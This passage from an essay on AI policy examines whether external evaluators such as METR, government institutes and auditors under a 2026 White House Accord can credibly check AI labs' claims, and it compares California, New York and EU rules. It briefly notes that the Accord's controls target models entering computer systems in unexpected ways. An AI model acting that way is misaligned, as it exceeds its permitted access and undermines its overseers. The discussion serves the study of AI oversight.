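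In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

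The point about authority is correct. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The argument from social ties is weaker, because METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

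These disagreements are evidence against capture, though weaker evidence than an outright refusal to confirm a claim. An evaluator risks less by disputing a threshold than by disagreeing with the company on the main question, and in November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". Each company will also form an internal safety team by then and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards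 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

The pledges carry no penalties, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. The companies also set the standards themselves, and six companies could adopt six different ones.

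The controls in the White House statement concern alignment, particularly whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check these controls thoroughly without examining any benchmark scores. The public may therefore learn something from the Accord about how the labs supervise their models, but it won't do much to verify capability claims unless companies choose to give their auditors a wider task.

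Audit firms stand to gain from the Accord, and some of them want stricter rules. Desai of Schellman had raised the question of who audits the AI auditors. The Accord leaves this open, since each company picks its own auditor. Requiring auditors to be accredited would resolve it, and would also shut out some of Schellman's competitors.

### What the laws require

The binding rules in California, New York and the European Union demand less of outside evaluators than the debate about audits might suggest.

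| Rule | What it requires concerning outside evaluators | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure much like California's, with no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
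| Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025 | Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, but may do it themselves | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Signatories commit to independent external evaluation, with exceptions | None of its own |

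A developer in California could comply with SB 53 by disclosing that no outsider had tested its model. This disclosure would still be useful, because customers who overlook missing information are more likely to notice an explicit statement. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes developers' statements about danger more credible. It has no similar rule for claims about a model's ability in mathematics or coding.

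The European Code goes furthest. Its signatories promise to use qualified external evaluators unless a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without relying on the company's goodwill.

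European manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Constantin therefore flatters Europe when she contrasts Anthropic's payments to Accenture with a European system in which, she writes, assessors have no commercial stake in what they assess. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly filling them with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and a French appeal court ruled in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. In this case, the inspectors' limited view did as much harm as the fees. An AI auditor who sees only the model a lab chooses to show her could make the same mistake.

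Anthropic supported the California and New York laws, but Amodei now says transparency is no longer enough. The Decoder reports that he wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, and a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Such a law would remove the weakness SE Gyges identified, because a lab could no longer dismiss an evaluator it disliked. It would also require the public to put more trust in the government.

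### Governments as testers

Government testers don't depend on fees from AI labs, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator has. But they also have their own reasons to prefer certain results.

The first difficulty is secrecy. When the UK institute set out its approach in 2024, it said it would publish only some of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. Held-out tests need some secrecy of this kind. But if a government announces that a model is safe, or too dangerous to sell, without revealing the questions or the pass mark, the public has to take the government's word, which many Americans trust little more than a company's.

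Political interest is harder to remove. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job is both to test models and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That September CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trailed American ones in performance and security. An agency with that job would hope to find this, but the finding may well be right, and outsiders can repeat the tests because anyone can download the models. CAISI's criticisms of American models deserve more weight because, like a company's admissions, they go against its own interests.

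A government may also control who uses the model it has tested. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to users the White House had approved. Officials who have restricted a model on security grounds would look foolish if it turned out to be harmless, so they have some reason to stress the danger. The British government may have a reason to understate it. In February 2025, on the same day it gave the AI Security Institute its present name, it signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. Nothing suggests that this changed a test result. But the government wants AI investment as well as accurate tests, and a skeptic can't see which it would choose if the two conflicted.

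Private and government testers aren't fully separate either. METR works with the UK institute and lists it among its funders. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If METR and the institute both confirm a claim, that is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

### Close enough to know, too close to believe

An evaluator who works inside a lab learns far more than one who can examine only the products it sells, but may come to share the company's outlook. Bank supervision, which Amodei uses as a precedent, shows how quickly this can happen. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. He described a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him that within three weeks on the job they had seen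 capture set in.

The earlier worked example can show when closeness is worth the risk. Suppose an outsider who is certainly honest confirms a true claim with probability 0.75 and a false one with probability 0.25, because she knows little about how the lab got its result. For an honest insider, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03. As before, a captured evaluator confirms any claim with probability 0.95, and the doubter starts from 0.30.

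| Who confirms the claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| The honest outsider | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| An insider with a 10% chance of capture | 7.9 | 0.77 |
| An insider with a 50% chance of capture | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| The outsider and the insider with a 50% chance of capture | 5.9 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, the insider's report is more informative than the outsider's as long as the chance of capture is below about one in three. People will disagree about whether METR or Accenture meets that condition. Someone who knows METR's record may put the risk at 10% and learn a great deal from its reports, but a reader who has only heard that its staff share a building with lab employees may put it at 50% and would learn more from an ordinary benchmark run by an outsider.

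The last row suggests how labs could persuade both readers. The two evaluators could be wrong for different reasons, so their agreement makes even the more suspicious reader much more confident. This is easy to arrange for a model on sale. Before launch, an embedded team could report how the lab got its score and what score to expect from the public version. Anyone could then test that prediction.

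Independent verification is much harder for claims about a company's internal work, such as the speed of Anthropic's research, because there is no public version to test. The best substitute for public testing is probably a second embedded team with a different funder, which the open letter's call for several evaluators would allow. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But evaluators who each examine a different subject can't check one another, so at least two of them would have to answer the same question separately and publish their findings before discussing them with each other.
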